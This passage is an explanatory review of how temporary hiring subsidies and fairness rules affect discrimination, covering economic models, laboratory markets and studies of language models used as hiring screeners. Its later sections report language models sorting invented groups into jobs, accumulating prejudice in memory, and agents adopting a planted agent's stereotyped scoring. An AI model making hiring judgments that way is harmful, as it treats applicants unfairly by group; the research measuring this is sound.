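The law may also limit the alternatives. Patty and Penn describe *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black firefighter stood to be promoted and it feared a claim of adverse impact. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was illegal. Separate cut-offs treat people differently by group more openly than New Haven did, so American employers may be unable to use them even where the models' results support them.

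### When selection itself does harm

Equal selection rates can also hurt a group by putting people into positions where they are likely to fail. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a model of lending where a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. The model covers a single round of decisions, and applicants do not choose whether to invest.

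In hiring, a worker's record could take the place of the credit score. Suppose success adds 10 points to it and failure subtracts 10. In group B, 20 percent of people have an 80 percent chance of success, 30 percent have a 60 percent chance, and the remaining half have a 10 percent chance. An employer that loses twice as much from a failure as it gains from a success hires only the top 20 percent, which raises the group's average record by 1.2 points. If a parity rule raises the hiring rate to 50 percent, the average rises by 1.8 points. At a hiring rate of 80 percent, it falls by 0.6 points because most of the additional hires fail.

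Liu and colleagues assume throughout that employers are more cautious than applicants need them to be, so the employer's own choice does no harm here. They also assume that rejection leaves a person's score unchanged on average. If an employer underestimates a group, it selects too few people from that group, and a parity rule is more likely to help.

Accepting the same share of the people who would succeed in each group is sometimes safer than equalizing selection rates. But it can reduce the number selected from the disadvantaged group if the employer, without the rule, already accepts a larger share of the people who would succeed in that group than in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the selection rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that rate would be 50 percent if the lost profit stayed within the limit.

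In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm that keeps the chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a tolerance the user sets. Such methods estimate the effect from later outcomes, according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), so an employer would have to follow its applicants for some time before using one.

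### When the groups expect different rewards

So far, I have assumed that the job is worth the same to both groups. If it isn't, equal error rates no longer equalize incentives, because the rule affects only the acceptance gap and not the job's value, w.

In Craig and Fryer's model, workers' reward for training also depends on whether firms have invested, for example in flexible hours or support for minority employees. Suppose that in Coate and Loury's main example, B's workers expect to thrive at only half of the firms and place no value on a job at the others. Under a common standard of 0.6, training is then worth 0.375 to them instead of 0.75, so 37.5 percent of them train. Craig and Fryer imagine employers who stopped discriminating after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but could not convince Black workers that they had changed. The workers still don't invest, and the employers' opinion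 of them falls again.

Requiring equal selection rates can weaken firms' incentive to invest so much that no minority worker invests either. Firms also have less reason to adapt their workplaces for a small group, because the cost is the same however many people benefit. Craig and Fryer conclude that policies aimed at only one side of the market will be ineffective.

Craig and Fryer propose "investment insurance". The government sees a less precise version of the employer's information, and if the employer turns down someone the government believes is qualified, the government offers that person a job. Firms get a similar guarantee for their own investments. In the model, no other policy does better, and some version of this one always leads to full equality. As tentative support, Craig and Fryer point to two American training programmes that also involve employers, Year Up and Per Scholas.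 Participants earned about 30 percent more than a control group, compared with an average effect of 9.3 percent in 207 other programmes.

Expecting lower rewards can alone have a similar effect. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models candidates competing for a fixed number of places, which go to those with the most merit regardless of group. One group expects to gain less from being selected, perhaps because of known pay gaps or because a language model suggests lower salaries to its members.

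Suppose a large market has two equally able groups, A and B, of the same size. The value people expect from a place ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. Competition pushes up the effort needed for a place until just enough people find it worthwhile. If half of all candidates get in, that effort is 0.44, and the selection rates are 56 percent for A and 44 percent for B. If only a fifth get in, the effort rises to 0.71, and the rates are 29 and 11 percent. The same difference in expectations therefore matters much more in selective jobs. The model covers one round, so it can't show whether expectations would adjust after a temporary rule, but Celis and colleagues compare the cost of changing expectations with that of adding places.

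### When beliefs do not correct themselves

In Coate and Loury's model, employers have correct beliefs about the workers they see. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, assume instead that society has a fixed and wrong belief about a group's ability but learns the effect of effort from results. Suppose ability contributes 50 points to the average result and effort contributes 10. If people believe that ability contributes only 45, they attribute the remaining 15 to effort.

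An evaluator who overestimates the effect of effort has more reason to encourage it, and does so by assessing the group more closely. The group then works harder than an equally able group, but the evaluator never uses its good results to correct the belief about its ability. If the market also rewards effort, the pay gap may narrow or even reverse while the stereotype remains. Equal outcomes under a temporary rule would therefore be weak evidence that employers had changed their minds.

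Overestimating a group's ability can cause larger errors. The group's results disappoint, so people conclude that effort achieves little. The evaluator then assesses the group less closely, its members work less, and their results seem to confirm that conclusion. Echenique and Li find that requiring equally close assessment of all groups can stop this decline by setting a minimum for everyone. The rule limits the damage but doesn't correct the mistaken belief about ability.

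Better information can also widen a pay gap before closing it. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) studies pay when skills are fixed and employers may be wrong about how common they are. Suppose half of each group is skilled, but employers believe that only 10 percent of A and 1 percent of B are. A skilled worker produces 100, an unskilled worker produces nothing, and firms pay what they expect a worker to produce. Without a test, average pay is 10 in A and 1 in B. With a test that is right 90 percent of the time, average pay rises to about 26 in A but only 4 in B, because employers still think most of B's good results are wrong. A perfect test would raise both to 50. An employer that introduces more accurate screening software could therefore widen pay gaps even though the software treats both groups alike.

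The table compares the rules and the two kinds of investment support in markets where applicants respond.

| Policy | Condition for lasting success | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind rule | The groups have the same costs and rewards, their records mean the same thing, and enough workers overall are qualified | One group finds the common standard harder to reach, or the software misreads its records |
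| Equal selection rates | The rule moves the group past the dividing line, or each selection rate corresponds to only one standard | Employers lower the standard until training hardly pays, or select people who are likely to fail |
| Equal error rates | Costs and rewards are the same, the test is equally informative, and someone can tell who is qualified | Costs keep the groups apart, incentives are equally weak, or errors among rejected applicants stay hidden |
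| Separate cut-offs | The software judges each group almost perfectly, and employers can keep the cut-offs | Employers' low expectations of one group become permanent |
| Subsidy for investing | The subsidy moves the group past the dividing line, and the better state is stable | The subsidy is too small, or it sets off a cycle |
| Investment insurance | Workers and firms come to expect each other to invest | The government cannot judge workers or workplaces well enough |

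## Laboratory markets in which a hiring subsidy is introduced and removed

The models so far assume that employers and workers react in some fixed way when a policy begins or ends. In a laboratory market, economists can set the payoffs, pay people to act as employers and workers, and watch how they react. They can also ask participants what they believe about each other, which is hard to do in real firms.

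Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tested a subsidy for hiring workers from the group that had fallen behind. Firms hired many more of these workers during the subsidy, but most of the gain disappeared when the subsidy ended.

### Green and purple workers

Dianat and colleagues recruited 268 people for 15 one-hour sessions at the University of California, Irvine. Half played firms and half played workers, and each worker was either green or purple for the whole session. In every round, the computer paired each firm with a random worker. The worker chose whether to train while the firm, knowing only the worker's colour, chose whether to hire. The table gives the payoffs in US cents when training costs 200.

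| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not train | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

If a firm believes that a share *q* of the group trains, it expects to earn 1,600*q* + 400(1 − *q*) from hiring and 1,200 from not hiring, so hiring is worthwhile only if *q* is at least two thirds. Training is worthwhile only if the worker expects at least a two-thirds chance of getting the job. As in Arrow's model, each colour can settle in a good state, where workers train and firms hire, or a bad one, where neither happens.

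Each session had four stages:

1. **Unequal costs.** For ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 and purple workers 600. At 600, a purple worker lost by training whatever the firm did.
2. **Equal costs.** For the next ten rounds, training cost everyone 200.
3. **Subsidy.** Firms received a bonus for each purple worker they hired, trained or not.
4. **No subsidy.** The last ten rounds had the same payoffs as the second stage.

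Five sessions used a standard subsidy of 200 for ten rounds, five used a large subsidy of 900 for ten rounds, and five used a long subsidy of 200 for twenty rounds. With a subsidy of 200, hiring a purple worker was worthwhile if the firm expected at least half of them to have trained, down from two thirds without the subsidy. With a subsidy of 900, hiring a purple worker was the better choice even if none of them had trained, because the firm earned at least 1,300 from the hire.

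Before each round, everyone saw the average training and hiring rates for workers of each colour over all earlier rounds. Firms also learned whether the worker they had just met had trained, even if they had not hired that worker, so selective feedback can't explain the results.

### Hiring during the subsidy and after it

Each cell in the table gives the percentage for green workers, then for purple workers.

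| Stage | Standard: trained | Standard: hired | Large: trained | Large: hired | Long: trained | Long: hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | 90 / 7 | 91 / 14 | 92 / 14 | 90 / 17 | 88 / 5 | 84 / 10 |
| Equal costs | 86 / 50 | 89 / 52 | 89 / 58 | 90 / 54 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 63 |
| Subsidy | 76 / 65 | 73 / 70 | 78 / 69 | 72 / 86 | 74 / 88 | 69 / 85 |
| No subsidy | 80 / 48 | 72 / 42 | 83 / 59 | 78 / 52 | 80 / 67 | 71 / 63 |

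Ten rounds of unequal costs created a gap that persisted after costs became equal. But purple workers did not stay in the bad state, since only 12 percent of them never trained in the second stage. Twenty-seven percent trained in every round, compared with 75 percent of green workers.

The subsidy removed or reversed the hiring gap, and purple workers trained more. When it ended, firms' hiring of purple workers fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. After the standard subsidy, firms hired them less often than before it began. The large subsidy did no better, although Dianat and colleagues designed it to last as long as the unequal costs had and to create an equally strong incentive in the opposite direction.

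The large subsidy only partly mirrored the unequal costs. The unequal costs applied directly to workers, before anyone had seen any results. The subsidy applied to firms, so workers had to trust that firms would act in their own interest, and only 69 percent of workers trained, although firms hired 86 percent. The displayed averages also still included the twenty earlier rounds.

The hiring gap fell from 20 points before the long subsidy to 8 points after it ended, which Dianat and colleagues interpret as a somewhat longer-lived effect. The gap narrowed because firms hired fewer green workers, 71 percent instead of 83. They hired 63 percent of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, and purple workers trained no more than they had before it. These sessions also started with a smaller gap than the others, so they are weak evidence that a longer subsidy produces a lasting gain.

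Firms' hiring of green workers fell by 14 to 18 points during the subsidy in all three versions. The payoffs don't explain this drop. Each firm met only one worker at a time, so hiring a purple worker did not mean turning away a green one, and well over two thirds of green workers still trained.

### Beliefs that barely moved

In every round, Dianat and colleagues asked firms how likely their worker was to have trained, and rewarded accurate answers. Across all participants, 85 percent of decisions were the best choice given the participant's stated beliefs. Firms' beliefs about purple workers improved after the unequal costs ended, but rose only slightly during the subsidy. Given these beliefs, hiring purple workers was clearly worthwhile with the subsidy, but often not without it.

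Dianat and colleagues tested this explanation directly by using the beliefs that firms stated during the subsidy to calculate how often they would have hired purple workers without the bonus. The calculated rates were 42 percent for the standard subsidy, 47 percent for the large one and 67 percent for the long one. After the subsidy ended, the actual hiring rates were 42, 52 and 63 percent. Firms had mostly been responding to the bonus, and once it was gone they acted on much the same beliefs as before.

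Employers' slowness to revise their beliefs matters most under the large and long subsidies. During these, 69 and 88 percent of purple workers trained, respectively, so a firm that expected this to continue should have kept hiring them after the subsidy ended. Under the standard subsidy, only 65 percent trained, just below the two thirds that firms needed without a bonus, so even firms with up-to-date beliefs would on average have had reason to stop. A temporary subsidy can therefore fail because too few workers respond to it, or because enough respond but employers don't revise their opinion of the group.

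The participants do not seem to have developed a dislike of purple workers, since firms that acted against their own stated beliefs hired purple workers about as often as green ones, or more often.

### When a secure job weakens the reason to train

Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium could not arise in this market, because better prospects of a job always made training more attractive. If *p* is the chance of getting the job, training is worth

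600*p* − 400

to a worker. Before the large subsidy, firms hired 54 percent of purple workers, so training lost them 76 on average. During the subsidy, firms hired 86 percent and training gained them 116. A worker who was sure of the job still earned 200 more by training.

In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, training is useful only for getting the job, so a worker who is sure of being hired has no reason to train. Experiments based on their model should therefore sometimes show the opposite pattern, with less training during a policy and more after it ends.

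In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) looked for this pattern with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. All the students played members of the disadvantaged group, B, while a computer played the firms and group W. The instructions did not mention discrimination or quotas. Students learned their training cost in each round and saw how often training led to the better job. They played ten rounds without a quota, fifteen with one and ten after it ended, not counting practice rounds.

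The experiment used three sets of numbers. For one, theory predicted that the quota would end the stereotype permanently. For the other two, it predicted patronizing equilibria, with training rising somewhat in one and falling in the other. The table gives the share of group B that trained before, during and after the quota.

| Predicted effect of the quota | Predicted shares | Average of all rounds | Last three rounds of each stage |
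|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype disappears | 10%, 40%, 40% | 45%, 51%, 48% | 43%, 43%, 47% |
| Patronizing, training rises | 10%, 20%, 10% | 41%, 36%, 31% | 31%, 27%, 28% |
| Patronizing, training falls | 40%, 20%, 40% | 59%, 46%, 48% | 63%, 38%, 50% |

The last row shows most clearly how a quota can discourage training. In the model for that case, trained workers get the better job 40 percent of the time before the quota, and untrained workers never do. Under the quota, those rates rise to 100 and 73 percent, so the advantage of training falls from 40 to 27 percentage points. In the experiment, training also fell, then partly recovered after the quota ended.

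The evidence that workers trained more after the policy ended is weaker than Dianat and colleagues suggest when they cite this study as finding a significant increase. In two of the three cases, average training over all rounds was lower after the quota than during it. Feltovich and colleagues find a general rise when they adjust for a downward trend in training over the session, which assumes that training would otherwise have kept falling. Even with this adjustment, the rise was not significant in the first case and faded in the second. It lasted only in the third case, where theory had predicted it.

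Students also trained much more than predicted in nearly every stage. Training rose at first after most policy changes, so Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may briefly try harder whenever conditions change. Kidd and colleagues had a similar problem in 2008. They reproduced most features of the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but did not reproduce the patronizing outcome. An earlier version of their paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes the extra training to a "certainty effect". People often value a guaranteed result more than its probability alone would justify, and under such a quota training guarantees the better job.

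Feltovich and colleagues point out that if real workers also train more than the model predicts, a temporary quota has a better chance of ending a stereotype. But their experiment could not test whether human employers would revise their beliefs, because a computer played the firms. Under the quota, it set its belief about group B to the share that had trained in the previous round, capped at the level of group W.

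The pattern that fits a real job depends on what the training is for. A certificate that matters only to recruiters resembles training in Coate and Loury's model. Skills that raise a worker's pay after hiring are closer to those in Dianat and colleagues' market, where a hiring subsidy encourages training but employers may still return to their old choices.

Helping disadvantaged competitors can also affect effort by making a contest closer. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) reviews a 1992 experiment by Schotter and Weigelt in which pairs of students competed for a prize. Affirmative action helped disadvantaged players, especially when the gap was large. In a later auction experiment by Corns and Schotter, a 5 percent price preference for bidders with high costs raised their share of contracts and saved the buyer money. Preferences of 10 to 15 percent also raised their share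 but were not cost-effective.

### Gaps that open or close without a policy

An early disadvantage does not always last, even without a policy to correct it. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a classroom game with green and purple workers in which employers see a test result before hiring. In related laboratory sessions reviewed by Anderson and colleagues, training costs for the first ten rounds ranged from 0 to 50 cents for green workers and from 50 cents to a dollar for purple workers. After that, costs for both groups ranged from 0 to a dollar, and nobody told the participants about the change.

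Training now looked cheap to purple workers and expensive to green workers. In one session, purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead until the end, and the same reversal occurred in a classroom. In another session, purple workers trained more as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten rounds to hire more of them. Employers were slow to notice the improvement because they could see whether workers had trained only after hiring them. Green workers stayed ahead in this session, and four of the six employers treated the colours differently when test results were poor or mixed.

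Group size alone can also make the larger group look better. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Davis in which participants saw values drawn from two identical populations, with about 80 percent of the draws coming from the majority. The majority therefore produced more of the highest values. When participants could choose which group to draw from, they chose the majority about 60 percent of the time, and about 70 percent if they had a list of each group's best past results. A recruiter who remembers mainly the best candidates could mistakenly favor the majority in the same way.

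Competition for a single job makes lasting gaps more likely. In *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) had 144 students take part in a laboratory market with no initial difference between green and purple workers. Each employer considered one worker at a time in one version, while a green and a purple worker competed for the same job in the other. For each set of participants, de Haan and colleagues labelled as advantaged whichever colour employers hired more often after a good test result. Chance alone would produce some gap under this labelling, but the gap was 25.8 percentage points with competition and 3.1 without.

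The theory explains the difference. An employer with one good applicant can hire that person even if the applicant's group has a slightly worse record, but an employer with two equally good applicants has to choose, and a tiny difference between the groups' records decides every such case. In the model, training is worth about 55 to both groups when employers choose between equally good applicants by tossing a coin. Once employers always favour one group, the value of training rises to 75 for that group and falls to about 28 for the other. So few members of the other group then train that employers stop hiring even those with good test results, and training becomes worthless to that group.

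The students did not go that far, and 52 percent of disadvantaged workers still trained in the second half of the experiment. When both applicants had good results, about 42 percent of employers did not consistently favour the advantaged colour, although they earned roughly 10 percent less in such cases than they could have. Most of the other employers still hired the disadvantaged worker if that worker had the better result.

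De Haan and colleagues did not test a temporary rule, but their theory suggests that equality would be fragile after one ended. Ranking software would make it more fragile if it broke every tie in favour of the group with the better record. Employers in the experiment showed some restraint in favouring that group, which kept disadvantaged workers training. Designers could prevent the software from favouring either group in ties by making it ignore group when ranking.

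### From people to updating software

Old records can affect hiring software in a way similar to how sticky beliefs affect human employers. Suppose a program replaced the firms in Dianat and colleagues' market and hired from a group whenever at least two thirds of that group's workers in its records had trained. The average training rates imply the following results at the end of each subsidy.

| Subsidy | Purple workers who had trained, all records | Subsidy stage only |
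|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 65% |
| Large | 47% | 69% |
| Long | 64% | 88% |

A program that used all its records would stop hiring purple workers after each of the three subsidies. A program that used only records from the subsidy stage would keep hiring them after the large and long subsidies. If purple workers had kept training at the same rates, the long subsidy would have had to last about 25 rounds instead of 20 to bring the full record up to two thirds, and the large subsidy about 260 rounds instead of 10. The standard subsidy would not have brought the record up to two thirds however long it lasted.

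The oldest records in this market come from a time when purple workers faced higher costs. They make the group look worse than it is now, so discarding them helps. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, a group's skill stayed the same, and discarding old data could undo the benefit of a temporary rule.

These calculations assume that workers would respond to a screening program as they did to human firms, which the experiment did not test. A real screening system would have less data on rejected applicants than the laboratory firms had, and a subsidy could also help fill that gap. Dianat and colleagues suggest that direct experience with trained minority workers might likewise change human employers' beliefs. They also cite a study of temporary affirmative action among US federal contractors that found lasting gains and attributed them to better hiring practices.

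The short sessions leave out other delays. The students could change their decision about training every minute or so, while real workers may need years to qualify and often can't start again if employers change course. The same people stayed in the market throughout, so there were no new generations and no older workers whose records could hold newcomers back. An hour-long experiment can show that hiring and beliefs respond differently to a subsidy, but its twenty rounds can't be converted into years of a real policy.

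## Language models as hiring managers

Employers now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge applicants. In most bias tests, the models give one-off verdicts on matched applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models this way, with 24,024 paired postings each, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. Such audits measure the bias a model brings to its first decision, but not what happens once it uses the results of its past hires to choose new ones.

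### A game designed for people

The main experiment with feedback uses a game that psychologists wrote for human players. The game grew out of an idea from bandit theory that a good first experience with one group can keep people from trying the others, as with the greedy learner. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) tested this idea online with 2,404 people.

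Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, turned this idea into a hiring task with 1,310 participants. Players advised the mayor of the invented Toma City on 40 vacancies. For each one, they chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis). They then learned whether the hire had succeeded, and earned money for successes. There were four kinds of jobs: those people associate with both competence and warmth (such as doctor), with competence only (lawyer), with warmth only (childcare aide), and with neither (janitor). Every candidate had a 90 percent chance of success at every job, but the players did not know this.

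Players still sorted the groups into different jobs. One player gave most jobs like doctor to Aimas and most jobs like janitor to Rekus, then rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither. Participants who only watched the mayor hire at random saw the groups as more alike. The stereotypes therefore came largely from letting people choose whom to hire based on earlier results.

Sorting the groups did not lower the players' expected score, which was 36 successes in 40 rounds whatever they did. They therefore could not tell from their scores that they had misjudged anyone.

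### Newer models sort more

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had sixteen language models play the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style. Each model could see earlier rounds in the conversation, so it could use past results without being retrained. The newest of these models came out in the first half of 2025 and are now well behind the best ones. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026, and the figures here come from its first version.

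Its main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group's hires concentrate in particular kinds of job. If p is the share of a group's hires that go to one kind of job, the index is

2 + the sum of p × log₂(p) over the four kinds of job

averaged over the groups and the games. It ranges from 0, when each group's hires spread evenly over the four kinds, to 2, when each group works in only one kind. The table pairs the average scores with invented job patterns that give about the same index.

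| Share of a group's hires in each kind of job | Index | Who scored about this on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 0.24 | Random assignment (0.25) |
| 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.84 | People (0.84) |
| 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% | 1.39 | The seven most advanced models (1.39) |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and ten random jobs rarely spread evenly.

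Each of the seven most advanced models had a higher average score than people did. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 with written reasoning, and its difference from people was small enough to be due to chance.

Within each family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which scored at about the level of random assignment. On standard bias tests that use single questions, newer and larger models show less bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, but in this game the differences between groups are pure noise.

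The index does not measure how many jobs each group gets. A model could give every group ten of the forty jobs and still score 2, by hiring Tufas only for jobs like doctor and Wekis only for jobs like janitor. An employer that reported only its overall selection rates would then seem to comply with a parity rule. A regulator would have to compare the rates for each kind of job to find the disparity.

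### Biases that form during the game

If the models had linked the invented names to certain jobs from the start, the same groups should have ended up in the same jobs every time. Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs across games, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (nothing in common). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that got jobs like doctor in one game often got different jobs in another. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was an exception at 0.30, matching the same groups with the same jobs more often.

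In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave five of the models single vacancies with no history, 400 for each model and style of prompt. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. With 400 hires, chance would produce an index of only about 0.02, so Claude's 0.23 suggests that it favoured certain pairings before it had any feedback. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had no prior associations because every score was below 0.25, the index for random assignment, but that benchmark comes from games with 40 hires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.04 in this test and 0.60 for variation between games, so its biases almost certainly formed during play.

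A screener can therefore create a group reputation that was absent from its training data, even if inherited stereotypes were removed from the model before an employer started using it. An auditor who resubmits an application with only the group changed might find no difference in the result on the first day, and would have to repeat the test after the model has received performance data on some of its hires.

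### What reduced the sorting

Asking the models to write out their reasoning helped only a little, as did raising the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random. Wu and colleagues also told the models to be fair, listed equality among the models' values, or described Toma City as a place that values diversity. These appeals only sometimes reduced the sorting.

Lowering every candidate's chance of success to 10 percent had a larger effect. A first choice then usually fails, so the manager has a reason to try another group. Still, only two of the ten combinations of model and prompt scored below random assignment. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning but 1.23 without it. Wu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with more realistic success rates, based on the model's own estimates that 6 to 87 percent of people could do each job, depending on the job.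 Its index was then 0.60 with written reasoning and 0.82 without, close to the human level in the original game.

Information about individuals lowered the index most when it seemed relevant. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Gemini and Claude still scored about 0.6 with the relevant details, so a fuller application does not always stop a model from relying on group membership.

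The most effective change was a bonus for variety, in which the mayor paid an extra point for the first hire from a group in a given kind of job, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. With this bonus, nearly every model except Gemini spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random assignment would.

The size of the bonus explains much of this. Each kind of job has ten vacancies per game. Filling all ten from one group earns a bonus of 2.9 points, while spreading them as evenly as possible across groups earns 6.7, and the expected number of successes is nine either way. A model that correctly weighed the bonus would spread its hires regardless of its beliefs about the groups. Firms in the laboratory market of Dianat and colleagues responded similarly to a hiring subsidy and returned to their old choices when it ended.

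Wu and colleagues kept the bonus in place for the whole game, so their experiment cannot show whether its effect would last after the bonus ended. The game may be too short for a model to learn enough for the effect to last. If the bonus ended after 20 rounds and hires were spread evenly, the record would contain only about one hire for each of the 16 combinations of group and kind of job. The chance that at least one of 16 such hires has failed is 81 percent, so a model that gives a lot of weight to a single failure could start sorting again immediately.

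The experiments with people offer a little more evidence on beliefs. With 807 further participants, Bai and colleagues paid a bonus for diverse hires, lowered the success rate, or made two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three changes made hiring more even. The bonus changed hiring about as much as the lower success rate did, but it narrowed the differences in how players rated the groups only half as much. The margins of error overlap, however. Players also spread jobs more evenly when they chose among future applicants, which hints at a lasting effect, but those choices were hypothetical.

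A diversity bonus can also do harm if the groups really differ in what they are good at. When Wu and colleagues made each group suited to one kind of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before using the bonus, but finding that out is the original problem.

### How far the game resembles hiring

Toma City has only one manager, so no rival employer can discover the people that manager overlooks. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, its candidates also don't decide whether to train. An accidental difference in reputation therefore can't become a real difference in skill, so the game may understate how long a bad reputation lasts.

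Other features probably exaggerate the sorting. A 90 percent success rate rewards a manager for repeating the first choice that works. In the main version, the manager gets no information about the candidates except their group, and it gets immediate feedback on whether a hire succeeded. A real employer sees a full application and may wait months to find out how well someone does the job.

A language model also loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone stores the record. A firm could therefore erase a group's accidental reputation by starting a new conversation, which it can't do with a human manager. But this would also erase anything useful the model had learned about the group while a temporary fairness rule was in force.

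### Opinions stored in memory

Many developers now give models a long-term memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of them from 2025, with three memory systems. Each model answered 100 ordinary questions, up to 30 percent of which the researchers had rewritten to include a prejudiced story or assumption. Every 20 questions, they measured how much the model's scores, such as predicted salary percentiles, differed between people who were identical except for their group.

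The gaps grew over time in several models but stayed fairly steady in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the worst case reported for DeepSeek-V3.1, the typical spread between groups rose by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale. Even when the stories concerned only one characteristic, bias increased in about 70 percent of the tests on other characteristics.

The experiment suggests how a reputation from one round of hiring could affect the next, though it does not show a model learning from its own hires, because the users supplied the prejudice. With one of the memory systems, a standing instruction to remain neutral reduced the growth in DeepSeek's bias only from 2.31 to 2.21 points. Having a second model label prejudiced memories before DeepSeek used them reduced it to 1.05. An employer may therefore need to check its screening model's memories as well as its instructions.

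### When models influence one another

Some hiring systems use several copies of a model, called agents, that discuss their decisions. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace of identical agents known only by numbers. Each agent had an 80 percent chance of success at any task. Yet after several rounds of random tasks and conversation, the agents came to see particular colleagues as suited to particular work. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

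In some runs, another agent then became the boss and assigned tasks based on past results. An index of how strongly agents linked one another to certain roles averaged about 0.9 with the boss and 0.7 with random assignment. This fits the hiring game, since a boss who repeats successful assignments also decides which evidence everyone sees. But these reputations were about individuals, not groups. Guo and Xu also had a language model look for stereotypes in the records. It found them in at least 98 percent of runs for every family of models, with or without a boss, so we can learn little from this test about what the boss changed.

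Shared opinions can also arise without a boss. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that populations of agents could develop strong collective biases even when the individual agents showed none. A committed minority of agents could move the whole population to a different convention. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that agents discussing real social groups mostly reproduce familiar stereotypes. The stereotypes spread mainly in the first exchange, probably because many agents already share them.

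The experiment closest to a temporary intervention is in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), in which four agents scored résumés for fit with a job over five rounds. Each agent assessed a different aspect, such as experience or impact, and saw the others' scores and reasons between rounds. The test used 200 pairs of jobs and résumés, each in 40 versions that differed only in the candidate's apparent gender and ethnicity. The models were from 2025 and 2026.

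For two early rounds, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent in a group to favour candidates in line with stereotypes. The other agents' scores soon shifted in the same direction, and the bias remained after the instruction ended. Using a different model for each agent did not prevent this. Even without a biased member, the agents' scores converged and changed less from round to round.

So the effect of a brief push can outlast the push itself in a panel of models, at least for the few rounds that remained. The mechanism differs from those in the economic models because the agents never learned how any candidate performed and only reread one another's opinions of the same résumé. Ganesh and colleagues did not test whether the effect of a brief push towards fairness would also last. If it did, timing would matter, since a correction in the first round would meet less resistance than one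 in the fourth.

### Similar models at many employers

The favoured group changed from one run of the hiring game to the next. Two employers using the same model with separate records might therefore develop different biases, and a candidate whom one undervalued could still get a chance at the other. Biases learned in training are more likely to be the same across employers.

A September 2026 study compared models from ten providers, most of them released in 2025, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. The models judged artificial worker profiles, based on US career data, that varied in race, gender and age. After post-training, they were 3.6 percent less likely overall to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. Changes in racial and gender bias were less consistent.

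The models' decisions also became much more alike. A profile counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave it less than an even chance of a callback. The share of excluded profiles rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Most of the added agreement seemed to concern skills and education, so part of the increase may reflect better selection. But among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for applicants over 40 and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

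The models made one-off judgments, so the study does not show them learning from their hires. But it matters for selective feedback, because if nearly all employers rejected the same people, pooling their records would still provide little data on how those people would perform.

A human reviewer may not solve this problem. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied the racial bias in the recommendations. Participants' choices tended to follow that bias. If recruiters do the same, their decisions will provide little independent evidence about the candidates the software underrates.
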